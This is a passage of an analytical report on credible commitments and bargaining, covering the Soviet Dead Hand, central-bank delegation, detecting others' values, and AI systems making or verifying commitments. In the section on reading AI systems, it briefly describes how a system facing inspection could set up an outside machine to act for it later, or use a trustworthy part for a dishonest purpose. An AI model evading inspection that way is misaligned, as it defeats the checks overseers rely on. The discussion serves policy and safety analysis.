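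Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the leadership could authorise a reserve command post to order a launch if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the general staff. It is not known how much freedom the officers there would have had. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the system's automatic mode had too little support among the leaders and that the system never operated in that mode.

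Former Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether the automatic system existed. Varfolomei Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, told an interviewer in December 1992 that it was in place. He said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it, but that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the US Defense Department. In September 1993 Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the trigger, told Hines and colleagues that it "was never realized". He said the chief of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

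Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had explored such systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several of the officials said the trigger had been deployed.

Podvig has the better evidence, at least for the mid-1980s. Belyakov is unlikely to have complained in 1985 about the neglect of a system that already existed, and his complaint fits Surikov's account of a rejection in late 1984 or after. The interviews record what officials remembered years later, and neither they nor the 1985 document rules out a trigger built later.

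Even in the accounts that describe an automatic system, the leadership or the general staff switches it on, so no Soviet leader had given up control in peacetime. The Soviet Union also did not try to explain its arrangements to the United States. Valery Yarynich, an officer who spent his career on these systems, thought keeping a deterrent secret was utter stupidity, according to an essay in West Hawaii Today (2012).

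Perimeter may have had another purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* report, based on interviews with Yarynich and another Soviet source, which says that the Soviets built it "to deter themselves". Leaders who feared an attack might launch their missiles on a false alarm. On this account, if they were sure that the country could strike back even after their deaths, they could take more time to decide.

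The Dead Hand is therefore weak evidence that states will bind themselves to automatic retaliation, and better evidence that they will appoint delegates to act after their leaders are dead. Blair reports that American commanders also had authority, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

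### Recalling the delegate

Suppose the newcomer in Vickers's example enters the market even though the first firm has an aggressive manager. The owners would now earn more by sharing the market than by letting the manager fight, so they have a reason to sack him. If the newcomer expects them to do that, the manager won't deter it from entering.

Economists know this objection from debates about central banks. A government wants people to expect stable prices. But once people have agreed on wages based on that expectation, the government can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected. People anticipate this, so they expect inflation from the start. A common remedy is to let an independent central bank control the money supply, under a contract that penalises it for inflation.

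Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that the government and the central bank, taken together, face the same temptation as before. The government has to enforce the contract and would sometimes prefer not to. McCallum concluded that such contracts don't overcome the motive to go back on one's word and "merely relocate it". (He also thought that a central bank might avoid inflation without any binding commitment.)

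A president who orders an AI system to retaliate has the same problem if she can cancel the order. Like the leader in Kavka's example, she may see once her rival has attacked that retaliation would only add to the harm. She could appoint a second AI system to stop her from interfering with the first, but then her rival would ask whether she could switch off the second. However many guards she adds, there must be something that she can't undo or doesn't want to undo. If she can undo it and her rival is relying on her not wanting to, her credibility depends on her own values. Those values could change, so she would again have a reason to fix them.

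This would not require her to fix everything she wants. A firm wish to leave the retaliation system alone might be enough, if it outweighed her horror at the result.

Recalling a delegate usually has a cost, which may be high enough to prevent it. In the example of the two firms, once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1's owner would gain 2.25 by overruling his manager. If breaking the manager's contract would cost more than 2.25, the owner will not overrule him.

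Economists disagree about how far this helps governments. Bilbiie (2006) finds, in two standard models of monetary policy, that the cost of replacing a central banker solves the problem only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the contract. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, answer McCallum by explaining where the costs come from. They argue that political institutions can slow a change to the contract, make it less profitable or prevent it. They cite the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation, because a treaty protects its independence and member states can amend that treaty only unanimously.

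These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A political penalty for recalling a delegate can be too small to produce the ideal monetary policy and still make delegating better than not delegating. In a single bargain with known stakes, the penalty only has to exceed what the principal would gain by the recall. But in the agreement between the United States and China, that gain could be half of all future resources, and hardly any ordinary political penalty would exceed it.

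### When the principal cannot recall the delegate

The recall objection holds only if the principal can act between the rival's move and the delegate's response. Before the rival moves, the principal wants to keep the delegate, because the threat may still work. After the delegate responds, it is too late to cancel the response. A manager who takes months to fight a price war gives the firm's owners plenty of time to change their minds, but an AI system that retaliated within seconds would give a president almost none.

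The objection also fails if the rival's move removes the principal. A nuclear strike that killed the Soviet leaders would have left nobody in Moscow to countermand the officers at the reserve post. Only a delegate could have deterred such a strike. Fixing the leaders' own values would have achieved nothing, because they would not have been alive to order revenge.

Delegates also have an advantage where power is divided or changes hands. A president's successor will not share her fixed values, but if she set up a central bank or an AI system, the law or the system's design may prevent him from dismissing it. Democracies would find it hardest to fix their values, but they could still use delegates.

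A joint enforcer works differently because neither side can call it off alone, which protects a promise. If China broke the agreement to share resources, it would want the enforcer to stand down, but the United States would refuse as long as it gained from enforcement. A joint enforcer would not protect a threat that would hurt both sides if carried out. If its only response to a breach was a war that would ruin both countries, both might prefer to cancel the war after a breach, and the offender would know this in advance. A joint enforcer is therefore more credible if it can punish the offender while sparing the other side, or give the victim what the offender took.

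The same features that make a delegate credible also make its mistakes hard to correct. RAND, an American research organisation, lists a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three ways a nuclear war could begin by accident. Inflexible agents can also cause problems in ordinary bargaining. *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining* (Dekel, 1990) analyses a model with two rounds of offers and finds that sending agents with restricted flexibility can cause harmful delays. But an irrevocable delegate does this damage only in the matters it controls, whereas a ruler who fixed a mistaken value would carry the mistake into every decision.

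Leaders may still refuse to give up the power to recall their delegates. Finnveden and colleagues grant that perhaps almost nobody would want to build a highly stable institution whose goal they could not later change. A state that kept an off switch would be safer from its own machines, but its rivals would have to judge when its leaders would use the switch, which depends on what the leaders want.

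## Whether rivals can see and verify what someone values

Rivals can respond only to values they know about. Ann could tell Ben that she has come to hate any share under $80, but anyone who wanted to seem stubborn could say the same, so he has no reason to take her word for it. She needs to give him some way to check.

### How sure a rival has to be

In the earlier example, Ann would have got $50 with her old values, so coming to insist on $80 leaves her better off on average only if Ben notices the change and gives way more than 62.5 per cent of the time. The less she demands, the more often he has to notice. If she insists on $60, he has to notice more than 83 per cent of the time, because she still loses $50 when he misses the change but gains only $10 when he sees it. If she insists on $95, the threshold falls to 53 per cent, but a rival left with $5 may well refuse out of anger.

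This threshold applies to adopting a new value. Suppose instead that Ann already thinks taking nothing is better than accepting less than $80, and she only makes that view permanent. If Ben fails to notice, she loses nothing by her own standards, since she did not want the $50 anyway. Fixing her view is therefore worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that he will notice. Poor visibility thus discourages people much more from adopting values for strategic reasons than from fixing values they already hold.

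Ben will rarely be certain whether Ann's demand is genuine. If he gives way, he keeps $20. If he holds out, he gets $50 if she is bluffing and nothing if she isn't. If he thinks her demand is genuine with probability *r*, holding out has an expected value of 50(1 − *r*) dollars, so he should give way only if *r* is above 0.6.

Bluffers can make that level of confidence hard to reach. Suppose that 1,000 people tell Ben they cannot accept less than $80, and 100 of them mean it. He has a test that 90 of those 100 pass. If 5 per cent of the 900 bluffers also pass, two-thirds of those who pass are genuine, and Ben gives way. If 10 per cent of the bluffers pass, only half of those who pass are genuine, and Ben holds out against all of them. The genuine ones then get nothing, even though 90 per cent of them pass the test.

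Ben also needs to know that the value will last, because if its owner can secretly reverse the change, Ben should trust it no more than a promise.

### What evolution favours when others can see preferences

Economists have studied the effects of making preferences visible to others in models of how preferences evolve. People in these models act on their preferences, but the preferences that spread are those that bring their owners the most money or food. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this approach in 1992 and used it to study people who tend to reject unfair offers.

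Suppose that one person can offer another either $50 or $20 out of $100, and the other can only accept or refuse. Most people would accept $20, but a few would refuse it. If the people making the offers can recognise the refusers, they offer them $50 and offer everyone else $20. The refusers earn more, so their numbers grow. If nobody can recognise them, they get the same $20 offers as everyone else and go home with nothing, so their numbers shrink. (If refusers made up more than three-eighths of the population, it would be safer to offer everyone $50. Refusers would then do as well as other people, but no better.)

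In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya published a more general model, in which any preference can appear and people meet at random. When nobody can see anyone else's preferences, people end up behaving as if they cared only about their own material payoff. A hidden preference can't change what others do, so it can only lead its owner to act against his material interest.

Visible preferences can move a population away from an outcome that is bad for everyone. In Myerson's game, two friendly players get 30 each and two aggressive players get 20 each. Suppose almost everyone is aggressive, and a few newcomers are friendly only to people who share their preference. The newcomers get 30 from each other and 20 from everyone else, so they do better on average than the aggressive players and multiply.

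Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that this can happen even if people only rarely see each other's preferences clearly. An occasional clear view can do more than constant vague impressions. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if what people see is almost uninformative, then however often they see it, any outcome is stable as long as each player would lose by departing from it alone. The newcomers then have the same problem as Ben. While they are rare, nearly everyone who looks like one of them is really an aggressive player, and being friendly to an aggressive player brings 0 instead of 20.

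Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) prove in *What to Maximize If You Must* that some degree of almost every kind of bias benefits its owner if others can see it, in almost every game where players can adjust their behaviour by small amounts. The direction of the bias matters, so if a little altruism helps in a particular game, a little spite would hurt.

In the delegation example, each of the two firms makes 4 units and earns 16. Suppose the head of firm 1 is slightly overconfident and acts as if every unit earned 0.3 more than it does. If firm 2 doesn't notice, firm 1 makes 4.15 units and its profit falls by only about 0.02, because small changes around the most profitable output hardly affect profit. If firm 2 does notice, it cuts back, and firm 1's profit rises by 0.38. The bias therefore raises firm 1's average profit if firm 2 notices more than about 6 per cent of the time.

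Ann's change of values ruins the whole deal whenever Ben fails to notice it, so he had to notice it far more often for the change to benefit her. A slight change can be worthwhile even if rivals notice it much less often than they would need to notice a drastic one, but it also brings a smaller gain.

Heifetz and colleagues also calculate how strong a bias would evolve when people can see each other's preferences in only some of their meetings. Their formula gives the following figures when the two firms' products are very close substitutes.

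| Share of meetings in which preferences are visible | Overestimate of each unit's earnings |
|---|---|
| **All** | 2.40 |
| **Half** | 1.26 |
| **One in ten** | 0.26 |
| **None** | 0 |

The first figure equals the bonus each owner offered when both firms hired managers. In this example, people who can see each other's biases evolve the same distortion that the owners would choose.

People might also fake a bias. In another version of the model, appearing more biased than they are lowers people's payoff by *c* times the square of the gap between their apparent and real bias. When *c* is 1, people end up with a real bias of 1.96 and an apparent bias of 2.45. Lowering *c* to 0.1 makes people look more committed, raising their apparent bias to 2.58, but it reduces their real bias to 0.74.

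The theorem does not cover choices between a few fixed options, such as taking or leaving an offer, where a slight bias may change nothing. Nobody in these models chooses a bias, but an agent that could choose its values would face the same calculation.

### How well people read one another

Frank's theory of emotions works only if people can recognise an honest partner at least some of the time. In 1993 he and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this using a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Players got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing.

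In one experiment, 99 participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would then play a game in which each could cooperate or defect. They could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each then played against the other two and predicted what they would do. Players who meant to defect had reason to seem cooperative, but the predictions were still better than chance.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, tested whether people can predict if a partner will cooperate. They ran three experiments similar to an earlier one and pooled the results with those of the original and two replications by other researchers, for a total of about 700 participants. In one of the new experiments, the predictions showed no sign of accuracy. In the pooled data, the odds that someone predicted cooperation were 2.2 times as high for a partner who went on to cooperate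 as for one who defected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.6. Sparks and colleagues left out people who had openly said they would defect, because their partners always guessed correctly.

This ability is real but weak. If Ben could judge whether Ann's demand was genuine as well as these participants judged cooperation, a convincing impression could multiply the odds that she meant it by at most 2.2. He would have to start out at least 41 per cent sure to end up more than 60 per cent sure.

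People do worse when they do not know what to look for. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. The students correctly guessed how their partners would treat them in 109 of 206 cases, compared with about 108 expected by chance. In 87 per cent of cases they predicted that a partner would treat them as they had already decided to treat the partner. They may have assumed that others thought as they did, or adjusted their guesses to excuse their own choices.

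The experiment also tested four gestures that an earlier study had linked to untrustworthiness, such as crossing one's arms and touching one's face. People who made these gestures more often were no more likely to defect. Students with more psychopathic traits seemed more cooperative to their partners, once Manson and colleagues controlled for the partners' own decisions.

People may learn very little about a stranger's trustworthiness from their face alone. *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies. In one, 131 students decided whether to trust strangers, and in the other, 266 students predicted how trustworthy strangers would be. Although the students had money at stake, their choices and predictions were unrelated to how the strangers had behaved.

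Rulers who negotiate know what is at issue and can question each other about it, so they resemble Frank's participants more than people making small talk. But they also have far more to gain from a successful deception, and more help in preparing one. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that higher stakes give people reason to work at both detecting cheats and misleading others, and that either skill could prevail. The experiments also measured whether someone would cooperate a few minutes later, whereas a ruler's rival would want to know whether the ruler's fixed values will still hold in ten years.

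People often judge a rival's values by his record. The record is useful if he has held the same values for decades, but much less so if he has just changed them, because it shows what he used to want. A vengeful ruler with a long history of taking revenge even when it hurt him may need no further proof, whereas a mild one who deliberately becomes vengeful would have to convince people some other way.

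### Reading AI systems

An AI system could in principle let others look inside it. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, which draws on work up to 2020, surveys several ways AI systems might make believable commitments to one another. Early writers on AI safety often imagined that two systems could read each other's source code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a model in 2004 in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither gains by submitting a different one, even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

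This works because the programs are short and fully visible. A modern AI system is a neural network with a huge number of trained weights, and its goals are not written in any line of its code. Leskelä suspects that people could even judge one another better than separately trained AI systems would, since people share an evolutionary history that adapted them for living together.

Very capable AI systems might rebuild themselves to make their values easier to read, because others would then offer them better deals. If so, commitments between AI systems would start weak and become stronger, and the first rivals with advanced AI would have to decide whether to fix their systems' values before they had a good way to prove that those values were fixed.

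Leskelä also doubts that inspection would be enough. Before allowing inspection, a system could set up something outside itself, such as another machine to act for it later. Designers could divide a system into smaller parts that are easier to understand, but the system might still use a trustworthy part for a dishonest purpose.

A government might understand its own AI system well and still be unable to show a rival what it had found. Handing over the weights would give the rival a copy of the system and a chance to search it for weaknesses. The rival would also need to know that the system it inspected was the one that would command the missiles, and that nobody had retrained it since.

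One solution is to build an arbitrator, a system far more capable than any of the parties, whose only job is to judge whether they mean what they say. If several parties build it together, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. The arbitrator would not have to punish anyone, so parties who could never agree on a common set of laws might still accept it.

It is hard to say how much more capable the arbitrator would need to be. Leskelä notes that people have billions of neurons, yet years of work had not let researchers understand the 302 connected neurons of a tiny worm. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on a system's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It would be expensive and would have to keep growing as the parties became more capable. They would pay for it only if the agreements it made possible were worth more than it cost.

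A network of partial trust might take less effort. Suppose system A can read system B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have worked together for years. A and C can then deal with each other through B. Long chains are less useful. If each link is 90 per cent reliable and a report is sound only when every link holds, a chain of four gives about 66 per cent confidence and one of five gives about 59 per cent, just below what Ben would need.

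These methods support promises better than threats, because most of them need some effort from the other side. Two parties who want to trade will each work to confirm that the other means to keep its word, but someone facing extortion has no such motive. As Leskelä puts it, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. If Ann expects Ben to refuse to examine her new values, she has no reason to adopt them. But once she has changed, Ben would do better to look, since he would rather have $20 than an impasse.

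Simple machines are an exception, because a rival does not need to study anyone's mind to understand a device that fires when it detects an explosion. Such devices suit destructive threats, but they are too crude for most agreements and can misfire when something unexpected happens.

If a delegate is as complex as the person or system it serves, its goals may be just as hard to verify. This problem is more basic than the secret contracts that owners might give their managers. But someone can build a delegate for a single negotiation and let the other side watch its training. A ruler's values come from a lifetime that rivals did not observe, so he will usually find it easier to prove his delegate's goals than his own.

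### When being readable is a handicap

An agent that others can read completely may also do worse than one that keeps some secrets. In the castle example mentioned earlier, an agent that cannot lie has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the agent will find out which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who isn't sure will only raid the surrounding fields.

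Suppose the defender loses 100 if the castle falls and 10 if it is raided. If the defender can lie, and everyone knows it, the attacker learns nothing from what it says about the castle. The attacker always raids, and the defender loses 10 each time.

A defender that cannot lie also cannot hide a weak castle by staying silent. If the castle is strong, the defender will say so, because the attacker will believe it and go away. The attacker can therefore take silence as a sign of weakness. The defender loses nothing half the time and loses the castle the other half, for an average loss of 50. On these assumptions, being unable to lie helps only if a raid does more than half as much harm as losing the castle.

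Inspection can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. If Ben examines Ann's values to confirm that she would refuse anything under $80, he may also learn that she would pay almost any sum to avoid a lawsuit, and threaten her with one. They could limit this risk by using a program that reads her values and reveals only whether she would refuse anything under $80. Ben would benefit too, because he would get $20 instead of the nothing he would get if he guessed her minimum wrongly.

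Answering only that one question would not save a weak castle, because the attacker destroys it once he learns the answer. The defender could instead decide whether to answer based on what the attacker has already committed to do with the information. Suppose he commits to leave a strong castle alone and to take tribute worth 8 from a weak one instead of destroying it. A defender with a weak castle would rather pay 8 than suffer a raid that costs 10, and a defender with a strong castle pays nothing, so either would agree to tell the truth. The attacker collects 4 on average. He also gains if a raid would have brought him less than that, which is plausible because raiders often burn more than they carry off.

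An arrangement like this is a commitment game with conditional disclosure, in which what each side reveals can depend on what the other has committed to. It lets parties prove some things about themselves without becoming easy to exploit. But the defender must be able to verify the attacker's commitment before revealing anything about the castle. If that commitment rests on the attacker's values, the defender must first find a way to read them.

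## What happens when both sides make incompatible commitments

Suppose Ann and Ben can each read the other's values perfectly and change their own. Whether Ann should make herself refuse any share of the $100 under $80 then depends on how likely Ben is to do the same.

### The game in full

Before they meet, each bargainer chooses to be flexible or fixed, without seeing the other's choice. A flexible bargainer would take any share rather than lose the deal, and a fixed one refuses anything under $80. The table gives Ann's share first, in dollars.

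| | Ben is flexible | Ben is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is flexible** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Ann is fixed** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

If Ann expects Ben to be flexible, she should fix her values, because $80 is better than $50. If she expects him to fix his, she should stay flexible, because $20 is better than nothing. The game therefore has two lopsided equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither person would gain by changing alone. Ann gets $80 and Ben $20 in one, the shares are reversed in the other, and nothing in the game favours either equilibrium.

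In another equilibrium, Ann and Ben each fix with probability 0.6. If Ben fixes with probability *p*, Ann gets 80(1 − *p*) on average by fixing and 50(1 − *p*) + 20*p* by staying flexible. These are equal when *p* is 0.6, so Ann can't do better by choosing differently, and the same is true for Ben. Both end up fixed 36 per cent of the time, and each gets $32 on average, compared with $50 if both stayed flexible.

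The same calculation works for any demand. Let *d* be the share that a fixed bargainer insists on, where *d* is more than a half. Fixing and staying flexible are equally good when

*d*(1 − *p*) = ½(1 − *p*) + (1 − *d*)*p*,

which gives *p* = 2*d* − 1 and an expected share of 2*d*(1 − *d*).

| Demand | Chance that each fixes | Chance of impasse | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$60** | 20% | 4% | $48 |
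| **$80** | 60% | 36% | $32 |
| **$95** | 90% | 81% | $9.50 |

These figures assume that Ann and Ben predict each other correctly. Ann should fix her values whenever she thinks the chance that Ben will fix his is below 60 per cent. If each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other will, both fix their values and an impasse is certain.

The figures also include only money, so they apply to someone who adopts a value to gain an advantage. The risk of an impasse, like the risk of going unnoticed, gives such a person a reason not to commit, but it gives no such reason to someone who fixes a view he already holds.

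### Moving first

If Ann fixes her values first and Ben sees this before he chooses, she gets her $80 without risking an impasse, unless he refuses some unfair demands on principle, as Yudkowsky would.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, show how much can depend on who is able to commit. One player proposes how to divide 12 euros and the other accepts or refuses. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing. When nobody can commit beforehand, a selfish responder would accept any offer, so the proposer can take all 12. When the responder can first bind herself to a minimum, she should set it at 10, and the proposer does no worse by agreeing. If both can commit at the same moment, the proposer has no reason to, since he can wait to see her minimum and then offer exactly that. (The people who played the game for money were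 less greedy than this, and responders mostly committed to about half.)

Committing first helps only if the other side finds out before it commits too. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, imagines two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

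Two bargainers may both rush to commit even when they risk making incompatible demands. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, and each rushes to fix a demand for $80. With probability *m*, both finish before either sees what the other has done, and both get nothing. Otherwise, the first to finish gets $80, and the other sees this, stays flexible and gets $20. Each is equally likely to be first, so each expects 50(1 − *m*) dollars from rushing. Someone who held back while the other rushed would get $20, so rushing is better as long as *m* is below 0.6. When *m* is 0.5, for example, each expects only $25, but neither would gain by holding back alone.

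### When a commitment may fail

So far, this report has assumed that a fixed bargainer is certain never to back down. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of Schelling's idea. In his model, bargainers do not know how firmly they will be bound. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) analyzes a slightly simpler version. Two people dividing a sum announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns their own cost of backing down, which is more than the whole sum with probability *q* and zero otherwise. Each then stands firm or backs down.

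Dutta shows that for any chance *q* of being bound, there is an equilibrium in which each person demands a share of (1 + *q*)/2 and they reach an impasse with probability *q*². If *q* is 0.4, Ann and Ben each demand $70 of the $100, reach an impasse 16 per cent of the time and get $42 each on average. The demand is related to the chance of being bound in the same way as in the simple game, where *p* = 2*d* − 1.

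If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. If *q* is 0.4 and Ben asks for $50, Ann will be bound while Ben is free 24 per cent of the time, and both will be bound only 16 per cent of the time. Under Dutta's rules, Ann averages $52.50 by asking for $75, so an equal split is not an equilibrium.

The economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008, using a model in which people can choose any demand and pay a small amount to commit to it. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains their reasoning. Nobody would pay to commit to $50 or less, because two flexible bargainers get $50 each. So if Ben commits, he will demand more than $50. If Ann plans to demand $80, she could do better by demanding the whole $100 four times in five and staying flexible otherwise. Against a flexible Ben, this brings her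 $90 on average instead of $80. Against a committed Ben, demanding either $80 or $100 brings her nothing, while staying flexible may get her what he leaves. The same argument rules out every demand short of the whole sum.

If commitments never fail, there is an equilibrium in which one person commits to taking everything and the other stays flexible. In another, each person chooses at random whether to commit. If they are dividing $100 and committing costs $5, each demands the whole amount with probability 0.9, so they reach an impasse 81 per cent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of $5. As the cost of committing falls towards zero, an impasse becomes almost certain.

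If an attempt to commit can fail, the lopsided outcomes disappear as well. When Ann tries to commit to the whole sum, Ben loses almost nothing by trying too, and he gains if her attempt fails and his succeeds. Both therefore try, and they reach an impasse with probability *q*², where *q* is now the chance that an attempt succeeds. That probability is 25 per cent if attempts succeed half the time and 81 per cent if they succeed nine times in ten, so in this model an unreliable way of changing one's values would do less harm than a nearly reliable one.

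Dutta's own results are more hopeful. He considers bargainers who might lose anything from nothing to more than the whole sum by backing down, and who both learn roughly how large the loss would be before deciding whether to stand firm. If both face the same loss, the one who demanded more has more to gain from accepting the other's offer, and so gives way. Each therefore wants to make the smaller demand, and the risk of impasse disappears. Dutta has in mind leaders who lose public support if they retreat. When the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government took incompatible positions on an anti-corruption bill, huge crowds came out for Hazare, and the government backed down. In a later model, presented in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta again finds that people who are familiar with each other agree at once.

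Someone who has completely fixed a value will not retreat, whatever the consequences, so he is closer to Crawford's bargainers than to these leaders. A ruler who gave himself only a moderate dislike of retreating would be less likely to reach an impasse, but his rivals would also have less reason to give way.

Repeated bargaining can help too. In Pei's own model, two people divide a new sum in every period, and their last agreed division becomes the default for the next. Accepting a bad share sets a precedent, so people have a reason to resist it. If they are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both demand half in almost every period. But they choose again each period, whereas someone who permanently fixed his values would choose only once.

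*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when more than two parties bargain, an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone must agree, but never if a majority is enough. A majority can go ahead without someone who has committed to demanding too much. A treaty that needs the signature of every power with advanced AI would not have this protection.

### Imitating people who cannot yield

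A bargainer whose values others cannot read may not need to fix them, because he can pretend they are fixed. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assume that a few inflexible people each demand a fixed share and never accept less. Everyone else can imitate them, and each bargainer waits for the other to give in first.

Suppose two people are dividing $100, one person in 100 will never accept less than $80, and a deal loses 3 per cent of its value each week. Ann and Ben are both flexible, and both pretend not to be. Ben could give in now and take $20. Waiting another week costs him 60 cents, but he gains $60 if Ann gives in during that week. He is willing to wait if the chance of that is at least 1 per cent. In equilibrium each gives in at a rate of about 1 per cent a week, which keeps the other just willing to continue. The longer Ann holds out, the more likely Ben thinks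 it is that she really can't yield. After almost nine years, anyone pretending would have given up.

An impasse lasts forever only when both people are truly inflexible, which happens once in 10,000 cases. But waiting still wastes about $60 of the $100, because Ann and Ben each expect a deal worth $20 in today's money.

The outlook is better when people can imitate inflexible bargainers with many different demands. Someone who asks for less can hold out more effectively, because her rival loses less by giving in. Abreu and Gul prove that as inflexible people become very rare, the delay disappears and the more patient side gets more. If Ben is twice as impatient as Ann, she gets two-thirds. But inflexible people would not be rare if many people had really fixed their values. If 60 per cent of bargainers were inflexible about getting $80, 36 per cent of meetings would end in a permanent impasse,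 as in the simple game.

### Commitments with conditions

Ann could commit to demanding $80 unless she finds that Ben has made an incompatible commitment. If Ben makes the same commitment, both withdraw their demands and take $50. But if his demand for $80 is unconditional, she withdraws hers and gets $20. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that AI systems might foresee this and stick to unconditional demands, since a rival can exploit any commitment it knows will give way to its own.

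A better condition would depend on how Ben would respond to Ann. The Center's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) gives an example in which Ann demands everything if she can prove that Ben would eventually accept whatever she demanded. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Ben gains nothing by fixing a demand for $80 against her, and loses everything if he is sure to yield, so his best response is to insist on half as well. They still reach an impasse if he fixed his demand for $80 before he learned of her commitment.

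In the model, each agent eventually settles on a single bargaining procedure, called a program, which can take account of the other's program. Bargaining begins once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. The agents report their demands and what they will do if they disagree, and they either reach a deal or lock in incompatible demands.

Most of the strategy comes before the agents fully commit. An agent can commit to some limits on its program, such as never accepting less than half, and leave the rest until later. It can also open or close channels through which it would learn of its rival's commitments, or prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. Changing one's values counts as a commitment here, and so does handing decisions to a successor with different values.

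The model does not assume that agents predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium. This makes it more realistic than the calculation that gave a 36 per cent chance of impasse, but it also means the model gives no probability of impasse. It does assume that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. These are large assumptions because values are hard to verify, though the post predicts that dropping them would not change which remedies look most promising.

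A reader of the post proposed a way to make clashes less destructive. Suppose Ann and Ben each want $51. Instead of refusing a deal, each destroys whatever the other holds above $49, and then another 50 cents for every dollar by which their own share falls short of $51. They end up with $47 each, which is much better than nothing. But both would need to have chosen this kind of commitment before they clashed.

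### Reducing the damage without agreeing on who would have won

Ann and Ben could also toss a coin to decide who gets the $80. Each would then expect $50 instead of $32. But if Ann is confident that Ben would have given way, she expects $80 without the coin and would turn down the toss. Even if she isn't confident, she has a reason to say that she is.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate it with a game of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve. The second player has a third move, conceding, which would give the first player a payoff of 8 and the second nothing. The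 second player would never concede, because swerving is always better for him. But conceding produces a higher total payoff than any other outcome, and the players could share the gain.

The players therefore agree not to play the game directly. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they write determines which moves they then make and who pays whom.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the papers |
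|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| **Only the first dares** | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| **Only the second dares** | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change how the choices compare, so anyone who would have dared in the original game should still write "dare". Both players can accept the new game even if each expects to win. Some danger remains, because the players produce the payoff of −2 with a lottery that makes them crash five times in twelve.

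This method would not help with the $100, because three of the four outcomes already share out the whole sum. Ann and Ben could only reduce the loss from an impasse, and that would not help if it made either of them more likely to fix. For example, if two fixed bargainers got $10 each instead of nothing, fixing would be less risky. In the new equilibrium, each would fix 75 per cent of the time instead of 60, and expect $27.50 instead of $32.

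Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider could solve this problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each write "fixed" or "flexible" on paper, and an investor expects both to write "fixed" 36 per cent of the time. He pays them $18 each in advance and receives the $100 if both write "fixed". They keep the payment whatever they write, so it gives neither a new reason to fix, and each now expects $50. The investor would have to trust them not to agree secretly to avoid both writing "fixed". Two states would also have to give an outsider whatever they had failed to divide, and it is hard to see who could force them to do so.

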